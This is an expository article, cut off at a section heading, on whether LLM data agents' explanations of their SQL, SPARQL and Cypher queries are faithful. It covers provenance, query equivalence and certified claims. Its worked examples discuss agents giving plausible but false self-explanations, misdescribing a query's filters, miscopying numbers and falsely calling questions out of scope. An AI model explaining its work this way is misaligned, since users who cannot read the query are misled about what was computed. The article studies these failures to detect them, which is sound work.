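# Faithfulness of language-model explanations when answering queries over databases and knowledge graphs

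## From a question to a query, an answer and an explanation

Large language models can turn a question in ordinary English into a database query, run it, and give the result in English. Researchers call software that does this over several steps, looking at the data as it goes, a data agent. Li and Luo (2026), in *Data Agents*, expect a data agent to plan its own work, communicate with people in natural language and learn from feedback. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, exclude systems that write one query and stop, because an agent's later steps can depend on what the earlier ones found.

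Many people who ask a data agent questions cannot read the query it writes. They read the text around the answer, which tells them what the agent computed, what the result was, and perhaps why it chose that approach. This text is an explanation, and it is faithful if it accurately describes what it explains. The database runs the query exactly as written, but the language model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the explanation is faithful. The query can answer a different question from the one the user meant, and, independently, the explanation can misdescribe the query, the result or the model's own reasons.

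### Tables and SQL

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row is a record, and each column is an attribute. The schema defines the tables and their columns. People and programs query these tables in a language called SQL.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, imagine a business analyst who asks which region earned the most per active customer last quarter, on average and not counting trial accounts. Without the quarter, the question fits a table of four rows, here called `customers`:

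| name | region | status | account_type | revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | North | active | paying | 100 |
| Brook | North | active | paying | 300 |
| Calder | South | active | paying | 250 |
| Dunn | South | active | trial | 50 |

This SQL query answers it:

```
SELECT region, AVG(revenue) AS average
FROM customers
WHERE status = 'active' AND account_type = 'paying'
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY average DESC
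LIMIT 1;
```

The `WHERE` line keeps only the rows that pass both tests, which removes Dunn. `GROUP BY` groups the other three rows by region, `AVG` takes the mean within each region, and the last two lines put the highest mean first and keep only that row. North's mean is (100 + 300) / 2 = 200. South has one paying customer, so its mean is 250. The query returns South, 250.

### Triples, SPARQL and Cypher

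A knowledge graph can hold the same facts without any tables. In RDF, the graph format of the web standards body W3C, every fact is a triple of subject, relation and object: Calder is in region South, Calder has revenue 250. The query language for RDF is SPARQL. As W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a working draft, sets out, a basic query consists of triples with variables in some of the places, and it matches wherever terms from the stored graph can fill those places. The following query, without the line that would declare what the bare colon abbreviates, looks for customers in South with revenue above 200:

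```
SELECT ?customer
WHERE {
  ?customer :inRegion :South .
  ?customer :revenue ?amount .
  FILTER (?amount > 200)
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. `?customer` must stand for the same thing in both lines, so the region and the revenue must belong to the same customer. When run on the four customers, the query returns Calder.

Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j, draws the pattern instead. Round brackets stand for nodes and square brackets for the relationship between them:

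```
MATCH (c:Customer)-[:IN_REGION]->(r:Region {name: 'South'})
WHERE c.revenue > 200
RETURN c.name
```

This also returns Calder. According to Neo4j's *What is Cypher?*, a query with the arrow reversed returns nothing. An agent that made this mistake and then told the analyst that no customer in South brings in more than 200 would be presenting a query error as a fact about the customers.

### What an agent does with the question

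An agent starts by reading the schema. The SQL agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) has one tool that lists the tables and another that fetches the columns of the tables that look relevant. This is trivial for a single table with four rows. But OpenAI's data platform has some 70,000 datasets, and Xu, Suresh and Tang report in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (2026) that finding the right table can take up much of an analysis. One employee complained about tables that look alike: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." Column names don't show that difference, so OpenAI's agent also uses expert notes, past queries and the code that produces each table.

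Next the agent has to match the question's words to columns, or to relations if the data is a graph. "Region" is easy to match, but no column is named "trials", so the agent must find out that `account_type` can take the value `trial`. Graphs add another difficulty because their entities and relations have formal identifiers that a model can seldom guess. *GRASP* (2025) considers the question of who was Governor of Ohio at the end of 2011 and concludes that a model needs help both with finding the identifiers and with the finer points of the query. The instructions in *KGVoyager* (2026) tell the model to search in everyday words for candidate classes and properties, then look at example triples if the connection between them is still unclear.

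Hechehouche, Antakli and Klusch (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN*, describe a matcher that scores candidates by how closely the spelling of their labels matches the user's words. When the best score is below 0.5, or several candidates fit, it asks the user to choose. In their sample output, the word "hands" is matched to an identifier meaning "hands empty" with a score of 0.54, just above the threshold. Similar spelling is a weak guide to meaning, and if a word is matched to the wrong column at this stage, nothing in the later stages shows the error. The agent at OpenAI asks a clarifying question when a request is incomplete and uses a default if the user doesn't reply. For a question about business growth with no dates, it might assume the last seven or 30 days.

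The model then writes the query, which some agents test before running. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes one such agent, built for a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. It submits each query to `EXPLAIN`, a command that makes the database plan a query without running it. If the database reports an error, the agent sends the error message back to the model, which gets at most two more tries. In the experiments, 160 queries failed this test at the first attempt, most of them under a one-line prompt, where the usual fault was missing quotation marks around upper-case column names. The loop got all 160 to run, but Rao and colleagues did not record how many then gave the right result. In every set-up they tried, about four to six of the 96 questions in a run still got a wrong result from a query that ran without an error. The loop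 cannot catch these because it responds only to error messages.

An empty result often triggers a repair too. The agent in *AutoSchema* (2026) treats one as a hint that it picked the wrong entity, relation or source, and is instructed to change the relation, source or tool after two failures on the same point. This is usually sensible, but an empty result can also be correct. If the analyst asked for inactive customers in the four-row table, there would be none, and an agent that kept rewriting the query until it returned rows could end up with one that no longer looks for inactive customers.

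Finally, the model puts the result into words. The Chicago agent gives the model only the first ten rows, although the longest reference result (the result of a query the researchers recorded as correct) has 77 rows. Sometimes the text has to explain why there is no answer. One version of the agent had a keyword filter that rejected eight of the 96 questions in every run. It rejected "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?" because its word list had neither "which" nor "highest". The user then got the false explanation that the question was out of scope.

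### Intent and silent failure

The user's intent is what the user meant to ask, including the definitions, scope and time period that the wording leaves open. The analyst's question leaves many of these open, so a query could run and still miss the intent. Dutta and Moharir list several ways this could happen: the query could total the revenue instead of averaging it, group customers by sales office instead of by the customer's own region, or use the calendar quarter where the company means the fiscal one.

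A silent failure is a query that runs and returns plausible values but does not answer the question. Zhou and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, for any data task that ends without an explicit error but with an incorrect or incomplete output. The example of the four customers shows how easily a silent failure can occur. The last column of this table gives the answer after a fifth customer, Elm, joins South with an inactive paying account and revenue of 0.

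| Query | North | South | Answer | Answer once Elm joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 200 | 250 | South | South |
| No trial filter | 200 | 150 | North | North |
| No active filter | 200 | 250 | South | North |

Without the trial filter, Dunn's 50 lowers South's average to 150 and the agent names the wrong region. The reply looks just like a correct one because it still gives a region and a round number.

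The missing active filter is harder to notice. All four customers are active, so leaving the filter out changes nothing and the agent correctly answers South. When Elm is added, South's average falls to 250 / 2 = 125 and the same query incorrectly returns North. (If the database stored Elm's revenue as a missing value instead of 0, `AVG` would skip it and the fault would stay hidden for longer.) Dutta and Moharir call the result before Elm is added a correct answer with an invalid trace. The trace is the record of what the agent computed, and a test that compares only answers would pass this result despite the fault.

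Like filters, joins, which combine rows from two tables, can cause such failures. Xu and colleagues list them among the common ways to invalidate a result silently. If a second table lists four sales contacts for Brook and one for each other customer, joining it to `customers` makes Brook's row appear four times. North's average then becomes (100 + 4 × 300) / 5 = 260, which is higher than South's even with both filters in place.

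### Four kinds of explanation

The reply to the analyst can explain four different things. They are easy to confuse, partly because a single sentence often explains more than one.

A query description is text describing what a query does, and it must match the query that ran, even if the user wanted something else. Suppose the agent ran the version without the trial filter and writes that it averaged revenue over active paying customers. The description is unfaithful because the query averaged over all active customers, including Dunn. Dutta and Moharir give the same case, a rationale that describes the agent as excluding trial accounts when the query included them. This may happen because the model also sees the analyst's question, which does exclude trials, and paraphrases it instead of describing the query. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture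 for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, give their explaining component only the Cypher query, so it can't paraphrase the question. It can still omit details, as in their example of an inaccurate description, which leaves out the year from a query about films released after 2000.

A result statement describes what the query returned, and it is faithful if it matches the returned rows. If the right query returns South, 250 and the agent writes "North, with 250" or "South, with 260", the statement is unfaithful. Agents do make such errors. In the Chicago experiments, one query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues looked at 849 answers that should have repeated a single whole number of at least 1,000, and only 399 of them (47%) repeated it exactly. About a fifth of the answers in the earlier runs had the number right, and from a certain run onward all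 of them did, although nobody had changed the agent's code. The researchers suspect a change in how the provider served the model but could not confirm it, so the 47% should not be taken as the rate at which models miscopy numbers in general.

After running the query without the trial filter, a model might write "North has the highest average revenue per active paying customer, at 200". As a result statement, this is correct because the query returned North and 200. But "per active paying customer" is a query description, and it is false. A reader who checked only the region and the number against the result would miss the error.

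Provenance is the record of which stored rows or triples a result came from, and how. It must match the actual derivation, and database theory defines exactly what that means. South's 250 comes from Calder's row alone, while South's first place also depends on Arden's and Brook's. A reply that cited Calder and Dunn as the source of the 250 would give unfaithful provenance and wrongly suggest that the average included trial accounts. A database engine can track the rows while it computes, but a list of sources that the model writes afterwards is only more generated text. OpenAI's agent links each answer to the results of its queries, which lets an employee check the figures, but these links are not provenance, because a row reading "South, 250" does not show which customers are in it.

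A self-explanation is a model's account of why it chose an interpretation, a query or an answer. To be faithful, it has to describe what actually led the model to that choice. Suppose the agent left out the active filter because it was copying the pattern of an old query in its prompt. When the analyst asks why the filter is missing, the agent replies that every customer in the table is active. This is true of the four customers and would be a decent reason, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model never looked at the `status` column.

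Researchers disagree about how much to expect of self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that they reflect real introspection, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predict a model's behaviour better after seeing its self-explanations. Their accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry some information about how a model decides, but these results are averages, and the analyst cannot use them to tell whether the sentence about the missing filter is true.

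### Faithful, correct and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the usual definitions. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Neither property implies the other. The paper warns of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong output.

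Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation of a model's reasoning is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. This is a serious obstacle for self-explanations. It does not apply to query descriptions and result statements, because the query and the result are on record, and anyone who reads SQL can compare the text with them. The four kinds of explanation therefore differ a good deal in how hard they are to test.

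They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. This applies to descriptions of queries too. Xu and colleagues show a query of more than 180 lines, which no single sentence could describe completely. Some omissions matter more to the reader than others. The analyst can do without a mention of the sorting but needs to be told about the trial accounts. Pusch and colleagues scored their summaries by two rules. Under the strict rule, a one-sentence summary that leaves out a year from the filter is wrong. Under the relaxed rule, the omission is acceptable if the year appears in the longer step-by-step text.

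A faithful description is most useful when the query is wrong. Suppose again that the agent has run the query without the trial filter and got North. If it writes "average revenue over all active customers, trials included", the analyst can see that this is not what she asked for. If it writes "excluding trials", she can't see the mistake from the description, and the better the sentence reads, the less reason she has to look further. An unfaithful description can also do harm when the query is right, because an analyst who is wrongly told that the figure for South includes trials may reject a correct answer.

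Pusch and colleagues give an example from a graph of mathematical software and publications. A user asks which authors "graphclust" has. The model writes a query for a publication of that name, which returns nothing, and faithfully describes the query as listing who wrote the publication graphclust. The user replies that graphclust is a software package, and the model's revised query returns the name Tabea Rebafka. The description helped because it included the word "publication", which the user knew was wrong. The first reply also included the model's plausible assessment that the query pattern was sensible, since publications have authors, but this did not help.

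The missing active filter is a harder test because the answer, South, is correct, so the analyst has no reason to suspect the query. Only a description such as "all paying customers, active or not" would let her correct the query before Elm joins.

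## What can be proved about a query, its result and a claim

The query without the active filter gives the same answer as the correct query on the four customers, and the difference appears only when Elm is added. Running two queries on the current data therefore cannot rule out this kind of fault. A proof that the queries are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every database with this schema, could rule it out.

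### Proving that two queries are equivalent

An and Rigger (2026) explain in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* that a single database on which two queries return different results is enough to show that the queries are not equivalent. Here, a table that contains only Elm is enough. The correct query finds no active customer and returns nothing, while the faulty one returns South, 0. Proving equivalence requires covering infinitely many databases. This problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve it for every pair of SQL queries.

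No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent, because SQL can express logical formulas. *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) translates first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is", into SQL. The operator `EXCEPT`, which removes one query's rows from another's, expresses "not". For any formula, one can therefore write a query that returns something if the formula is true of the database and nothing if it is false. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything, such as a query ending in `WHERE 1 = 0`, exactly when the formula is false in every finite database. A program that could decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether a formula is true in some finite database, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows is impossible.

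Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, proved Trakhtenbrot's theorem in a form that a computer can check. They start from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about a set of dominoes, each with one string of letters on the top half and another on the bottom half. The player has to lay out a row of dominoes that spells the same word along the top and the bottom, and may use each domino as often as needed. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether this is possible. They turn each puzzle into a formula that is true in some finite structure exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given formula is true in some finite structure would also solve the puzzles. One relation between pairs of things, like a table with two columns, is enough for the proof. If all the tables have only one column, the question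 becomes decidable.

A program can still find a difference between two queries, if there is one, by checking all finite databases one after another. If the queries are equivalent, the search never ends. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to this problem. A sound verifier never accepts two queries that are not equivalent, but it can fail to recognise equivalent ones. A complete verifier rejects a pair only when it has found a counterexample, but it typically searches only tables up to a chosen size, so passing shows only that the queries give the same results on tables up to that size.

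One of their examples shows how such a proof works. A table lists hotels with their stars and prices. One query returns the hotels with fewer than four stars. The other returns the same hotels and then adds, with `UNION ALL`, every hotel that costs less than 500. Ding and colleagues represent each query as a function that gives the number of times a row *t* appears in the result. Write hotel(t) for the number of times the row appears in the table, and let a condition in square brackets equal 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

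```
f1(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]
f2(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4]
```

For a three-star hotel that costs 400, f1 is 2 and f2 is 1, so the queries are not equivalent.

Duplicates matter here, as they did when a join repeated Brook's row four times and raised North's average. They also make it harder to decide whether one query's result always lies within another's. For simple queries that only join tables, match values and pick columns, an algorithm can decide this if duplicates are ignored, although the problem is NP-complete and so may take very long in the worst case. *Attacking Diophantus* (2026) reports that whether any algorithm can decide it when duplicates count was still an open question after more than thirty years.

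### Which rows a result came from

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) sets out a method for recording where each result of a query came from. The method gives each row a name and does the same arithmetic with the names as one would do to count rows. When a join combines two rows, the method multiplies their names, because the result needs both. When several rows collapse into one row of the result, it adds their names, because any one of them would have been enough. A filter multiplies by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails.

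The query in this example joins `customers` with the sales contacts, keeps active paying customers and lists their regions. Let a, b, c and d be the rows of Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunn in `customers`. In the contacts table, let w be Arden's contact, x1 to x4 Brook's four contacts, y Calder's and z Dunn's.

| Customer | Region | After the join and the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | North | aw |
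| Brook | North | bx1, bx2, bx3, bx4 |
| Calder | South | cy |
| Dunn | South | dz × 0 = 0 |

Listing only the regions collapses these rows, so the names add up:

```
North:  aw + bx1 + bx2 + bx3 + bx4
South:  cy
```

These are provenance polynomials. Each term is one way of deriving the result, and North has five. Replacing every name with 1 makes North's polynomial equal 5, the number of rows the faulty join averaged over when it gave 260. Setting b to 0 shows what would happen without Brook. Only aw remains, so North would stay in the list.

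Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same result as annotating the stored rows with those values and running the query again. The values can be numbers, which count copies, or true and false, which show whether a result remains when some rows are missing. More generally, they can come from any commutative semiring, a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual laws of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction. Green and colleagues also showed that the standard rules for rearranging joins, unions and filters hold for annotated tables only if the annotations form a commutative semiring.

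A plain list of contributing rows contains less information than a provenance polynomial. In an example from "Provenance Semirings", two results both come from stored rows r and s, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be untrustworthy, setting it to 0 turns the first polynomial into 0 and the second into 2s², so only the second result still has support. A list can't show this difference because it would contain r and s for both results.

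The original theory covers filters, joins, unions and the choice of columns, but not the analyst's average. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extends it to totals and similar functions, and *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a working system that also handles duplicates and the subtraction of one result from another. *ProvSQL* restricts the functions to those that can be computed on parts of the data and then combined, such as a sum or a minimum. An average does not qualify, because the mean of two groups' means is not always the mean of all their members, but it can be computed from a sum and a count, which both qualify. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) rewrites the query so that an ordinary database system returns the polynomials with the result.

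In a knowledge graph, a query that matches several triples is a kind of join, so the names of the triples are multiplied. Calder appears in the result of the SPARQL query about revenue above 200 through the product of two triples, one for the region and one for the revenue. Provenance is harder to capture for the full SPARQL language. *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (2012) discusses a claim that the existing semirings with a form of subtraction cannot capture all of it.

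### Sentences built from provenance

The database engine computes the provenance, so a program can write an explanation from it without asking a language model what happened. In *Explaining Natural Language Query Results*, Deutch, Frost and Gilad built such a program for a database of academic publications. When a model reads its answer out of a text, there is no such engine. For this case, in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) look for a part of the text that reproduces the answer.

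Their main example asks for the organisations of authors who published in database conferences after 2005. An older system that translates questions into SQL without a large language model produces the query and records which word of the question corresponds to which variable, such as "organization" to the organisation's name and "authors" to the author's name. The engine then runs the query and records the value of each variable. The program combines the two records to find a value for each word, then inserts the values into the question's grammatical structure. In the resulting sentence, TAU (Tel Aviv University) is the organisation of Tova M., who published a named paper in SIGMOD, a database conference, in 2014.

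TAU qualifies in five different ways, and five such sentences would be tedious to read. So the program factorises the provenance as in school algebra, where xy + xz becomes x(y + z), and mentions a shared author or conference only once. It also keeps the order of the factors in line with the structure of the question. In the example, the factorisation that fits the question has 20 elements, while the shortest one shown has 19. The program can shorten the text further by replacing names with counts, such as two authors and four papers. When Deutch and colleagues showed the texts to 22 people, these summaries got slightly higher ratings for detail than the factorised sentences, even though they contain less information, so people can evidently misjudge how detailed an explanation is.

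Such sentences are faithful by construction if the program has matched the words to the right variables, because each value in them comes from the actual derivation. In one example from the paper, the program swaps the variables for the organisation and the author and produces a sentence in which Tova M. is the organisation of TAU. That error is easy to see. A subtler one could arise if the translator applied "after 2005" to the year in which a conference was founded, a mistake that Deutch and colleagues mention in their introduction. The sentence would then contain the founding year, correctly taken from the derivation, but its wording would still come from the question, so a reader would probably mistake it for the year of publication.

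The method also covers only a limited part of SQL. It can explain why TAU is in a list, but it cannot explain an average or a nested query, so it could not explain the answer to the analyst's question. Provenance for averages exists, but in effect it lists every row that went into the figure, and Deutch and colleagues consider how to show this to users an open problem.

### Claims that hold in every possible case

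Provenance assumes complete data, but some data are often missing. Libkin (2015) describes the standard approach to determining what one can still claim in that case. An incomplete database stands for all the complete databases it could represent, called its possible worlds. An answer is certain if it holds in every possible world.

Suppose a new customer, Finch, is active and paying and has revenue of 500, but its region is missing and could be North or South. If Finch is in North, North's average is (100 + 300 + 500) / 3 = 300, which is higher than South's 250. If Finch is in South, South's average is (250 + 500) / 2 = 375, which is higher than North's 200. So neither region is a certain answer to the analyst's question, but the highest average is certain to be at least 300, because this is true in both cases.

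SQL does not compute certain answers. Another paper by Libkin gives the example of a query that looks for values in one table that are `NOT IN` another. If the second table contains even one missing value, the query returns nothing. Suppose the contacts table has only one row, with the customer's name missing, and the analyst asks which customers have no contact. One row can belong to only one customer, so at least three of the four have no contact. But comparing any name with the missing one evaluates to unknown, so SQL returns no rows. An agent that reported an empty result would be describing the result faithfully, but if it concluded that every customer has a contact, it would be wrong in every possible world.

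According to *Universal (and Existential) Nulls* (2018), ordinary evaluation is enough to compute certain answers for queries without negation, but with negation the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, applies the same reasoning to a result that the agent may have seen only in part. The missing data are the rows that the system did not deliver. In Zhang's example, a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a given account during March, according to the database as it stood on March 1. The system returns a first page of 100 rows and reports that the full result has exactly 343. The possible worlds are all the 343-row results that contain these 100 rows. Zhang certifies a claim if it is true in all of them.

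| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 343 accounts were reachable | Certified | Every possible result has 343 rows |
| 100 accounts were reachable | Refuted | No possible result has 100 rows |
| Exactly 12 of them pass a further filter, as on the page | Not certified | The count could be anything from 12 to 255 |
| None of them is in Ohio, as on the page | Not certified | The agent has not seen 243 of the rows |

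The interval in the third row comes from the 12 matching rows on the page and the 343 − 100 = 243 rows not shown. Any number of those 243 could match, so the count lies between 12 and 12 + 243 = 255. The agent could still truthfully write "at least 12". Similarly, the largest value on the page is a lower bound for the largest value overall. If the system reported no total, we would know only that at least 100 accounts are reachable.

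An agent can use these verdicts to control what it tells the user. Zhang proposes splitting each reply into claims of fixed types, checking every claim against the result and its recorded conditions, and generating the text from the checked claims. Any other prose would appear as uncertified. This would catch many false statements about the result, including miscopied numbers like the Chicago agent's.

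A program that checks a reply only against the returned rows may miss a false description of the query. For example, the reply might say "per active paying customer" when the query did not filter out trial customers. To catch this error, the program has to compare the reply's wording with the query's filters as well as with the rows.

### What each component can establish

Zhang distinguishes nine obligations that an agent's output can carry, and these four matter most for explanations:

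| Obligation | What it requires | In the example | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent fidelity | The query represents what the user needs | "During March" means when the contact took place, not when the database recorded it | A person, usually the user |
| Execution correctness | The system evaluates the query correctly on the stated version of the data | It uses the data as they stood on March 1 | The data system, while it runs the query |
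| Evidence | The system reports how complete and how exact the result is, and where it came from | 100 of 343 rows delivered, total exact | The data system, while it runs the query |
| Claim faithfulness | Every claim follows from the result and its conditions | "343" follows and "100" does not | An ordinary program, given the system's records |

The other obligations cover matters such as whether a saved answer is still valid and whether the agent changes its answer merely because a user asks, "Are you sure it isn't 100?"

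The last column shows why a better model is only part of the solution. A model that sees ten rows of a 77-row result, as could happen with the Chicago agent, can't work out the total unless the system reports it. Only the data system has this information, and Zhang argues that it should record it while the query runs, because the same data may not be available afterwards. A program can then easily check a claim against the record.

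A system could avoid every false certificate by certifying nothing. Zhang therefore proposes reporting three figures: the share of requests that the system answers, the share of answers with a valid certificate for each obligation, and the share of answers that the system wrongly presents as supported. A system that answered every request and marked every answer "uncertified" would score perfectly on the first and third figures but zero on the second.

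### Can a system establish intent?

According to Zhang, no mechanism inside the data system can establish that a query matches the user's intent, because the query is formal but the user's need is not. This is plausible because two analysts could type the same question about last quarter into the same system, one meaning the calendar quarter and the other the fiscal quarter. A checker gets the same input from both, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Whether it approves or rejects a query that uses the fiscal quarter, it will be wrong about one of them.

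This argument convincingly shows that a checker cannot be sure a query is right, but a checker can still find that a query is wrong. The analyst in the running example asked to exclude trial accounts, so if the table includes them, a query with no condition on account type fits no sensible reading of her question.

Companies can also narrow the gap by writing down what their terms mean. Zhang cites a study in which a short document defining the company's measures raised the accuracy of generated SQL by 17 to 23 percentage points, although on only one dataset. If such a document defines a quarter as a fiscal quarter, a program can check that the query follows the definition, but this doesn't show that the analyst meant a fiscal quarter.

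Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) point out in *SeQLean* that without a translation known to be correct, one cannot prove that a new translation is correct, or even state what this would mean. They therefore have a model translate the question twice, once in its default style and once for ease of reading, and try to prove that the two queries are equivalent in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A counterexample proves that at least one translation is wrong. If the proof succeeds, the translations can be wrong only if both are wrong in the same way, which Gadgil and colleagues consider unlikely.

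This seems right for slips in the SQL, such as writing "less than" where the question requires "at most". The evidence is weaker for intent, because both translations start from the same ambiguous words, and a model that reads "last quarter" as the calendar quarter once may well do so again. Zhang cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors, so switching to a second model may help less than one would hope.

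SeQLean can also test a query against a looser one. For example, if voters must be at least 18, the result of a query for the eligible voters in a constituency should always lie within the result of a query for everyone aged 18 or over. A query that fails this test is wrong, whatever else the user meant, but a query for the wrong constituency would still pass.

Another idea, which Zhang proposes as a research direction, is to run several plausible interpretations and ask the user only if the results differ materially. This would spare users many questions, but it would miss the active filter, which doesn't change the answer on the four customers. An equivalence check could reveal that the filter matters by producing the one-row table with Elm, on which the two readings give different results. The agent could then mention the choice even though it makes no difference on the current data.

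Asking the user gives the system information it lacked. Once the analyst replies that she means the fiscal quarter, a program can compare that condition with the query. Zhang treats intent as uncertified until a person or a clarification step settles it. Zhang also proposes attaching an interpretation record to each answer, a structured list of assumptions about matters such as the population, time period, missing values and ties. The user could confirm the record, and the agent could reuse it for later questions.

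A confirmation covers only the assumptions in the record, and it is useful only if the record is faithful. If the record wrongly lists "trials excluded" and the analyst confirms it, she will have approved a mistake. It would be safer for a program to fill in the record from the query where it can. Zhang leaves open which assumptions a program can extract this way and which the agent has to ask about. People don't always know what they want until they have seen a result, so even a sincere answer to a clarifying question may change.

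A system that can't settle the intent of every question can still try to limit how often it gets the intent wrong. Such a guarantee is easy to misread, because the error rate among answered requests can be higher than the rate among all requests. Suppose an agent misinterprets at most 5% of all requests but answers only a fifth of them. In the worst case, all the misinterpreted requests are among those it answers, and the error rate among its answers is 0.05 / 0.2 = 25%. The guarantee also depends on the labels used to calibrate it. Zhang cites a text-to-SQL benchmark on which a method designed to keep the error rate at 10% had a rate of 17% to 20% when experts judged the queries. The designers had calibrated the method by comparing query results, so it inherited the weaknesses of that comparison.

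### What the proofs take for granted

SeQLean lets users state assumptions about their data, for instance that a total always equals quantity times price. Every theorem lists the assumptions it relies on. If all customers are assumed to be active, there is a valid proof that the queries with and without the active filter are equivalent. When Elm, an inactive customer, joins, the assumption becomes false and the theorem no longer applies to this table. The proof does not change, so someone has to notice that the assumption no longer holds.

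A proof also depends on how closely its model of SQL matches the real software. SeQLean treats decimal numbers as exact fractions and ignores duplicate rows. It therefore treats a query that lists the region of every customer as equivalent to one that lists each region once. With four customers in two regions, an ordinary database returns four rows for the first query and two for the second. Bugs in the software can also affect the result. Ding and colleagues mention earlier work that found bugs in the optimisers of Apache Calcite and MySQL, two widely used database programs. An optimiser is supposed to replace a query with a faster equivalent one, but these sometimes chose one that was not equivalent. With a bug like this, even a provably correct query can return a wrong result.

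Certified claims have similar weak points. The verdict on "343" depends on the total that the system reported. If the software stopped counting at 343 and reported this as the exact total, the check would certify a false claim. Zhang therefore wants every guarantee to list the components it depends on, and wants these components to be few, small and well tested.

Even if all of them work, the certificate covers only what the database contains, which may be wrong or incomplete. In Zhang's example, someone corrects an error in the data on March 10. The claim that the database showed 343 reachable accounts on March 1 is still true, but the actual number may have been different, and a fraud report that reuses the old figure could be wrong. When a query finds no matching events, there may have been none, or the database may not cover the period.

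The analyst faces the same limit. Suppose a clerk has entered Dunn's trial account as a paying one. South's average is then (250 + 50) / 2 = 150, and the query with both filters returns North, 200. The query matches her intent, the provenance is accurate and the result statement is certified, but South actually earned the most per paying customer.

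## Benchmark evidence on queries that run but answer the wrong question

No program can prove that a query matches what the user meant, so researchers estimate how often agents succeed by comparing their queries with ones that people have written. Each question in a benchmark has a database and a reference query, which the benchmark's creators recorded as correct. The usual measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the agent's query returns the same result as the reference query on that question's database.

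### Execution accuracy

The popular benchmark BIRD treats two query results as the same if they contain the same set of rows, regardless of the order of the rows or how many times each appears (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, *SpotIt*, 2025).

Suppose a benchmark includes the analyst's question and the four customers, and its reference query has both filters and returns South, 250.

| Agent's query | Result | Verdict | Does the query answer the question? |
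|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | South, 250 | Pass | Yes |
| No active filter | South, 250 | Pass | No |
| Both filters, region only | South | Fail | Yes |
| No trial filter | North, 200 | Fail | No |

The second query passes because all four customers happen to be active. The third returns the region the analyst asked for but fails because its result lacks the average column. An error in the reference query can also reverse the verdicts. If that query omitted the trial filter, its result would be North, 200. The correct query would then fail, and a query with the same omission would pass.

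*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes both distortions but still uses execution accuracy for its own labels, because the alternatives are less practical. Comparing the text of the two queries rejects a correct query that is written differently, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two queries are equivalent.

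### Recent scores

BIRD has 1,534 public development questions on 11 databases and a hidden test set. Spider 2.0 is harder because it uses the large schemas of real companies. The scores below come from different years and set-ups, so they do not form a ranking.

| Benchmark | System | Score | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, hidden test set | AskData | 81.95% | 2025 |
| BIRD, development questions | Best on the leaderboard | 76.14% | 2025 |
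| Spider 2.0, 135 questions | GPT-5 | 42.2% | 2025 |
| Insurance questions, SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1% | 2026 |
| Insurance questions, SPARQL | GPT-4 | 54.2% | 2023 |

The second and third scores are from Klopfenstein and colleagues, who considered GPT-5's result competitive with the top of the Spider 2.0 leaderboard at the time. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, collect the other three from earlier work. Stronger models have come out since, so today's best systems probably score higher.

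The last score is for a knowledge graph, and it is too old to show what current models can do with SPARQL. GPT-4 scored lower, at 16.7%, when it wrote SQL for the same insurance data. This does not show that graphs are easier to query, because only the graph came with a machine-readable description of the kinds of things it contains and how they may be related (an ontology).

### Errors in the reference queries

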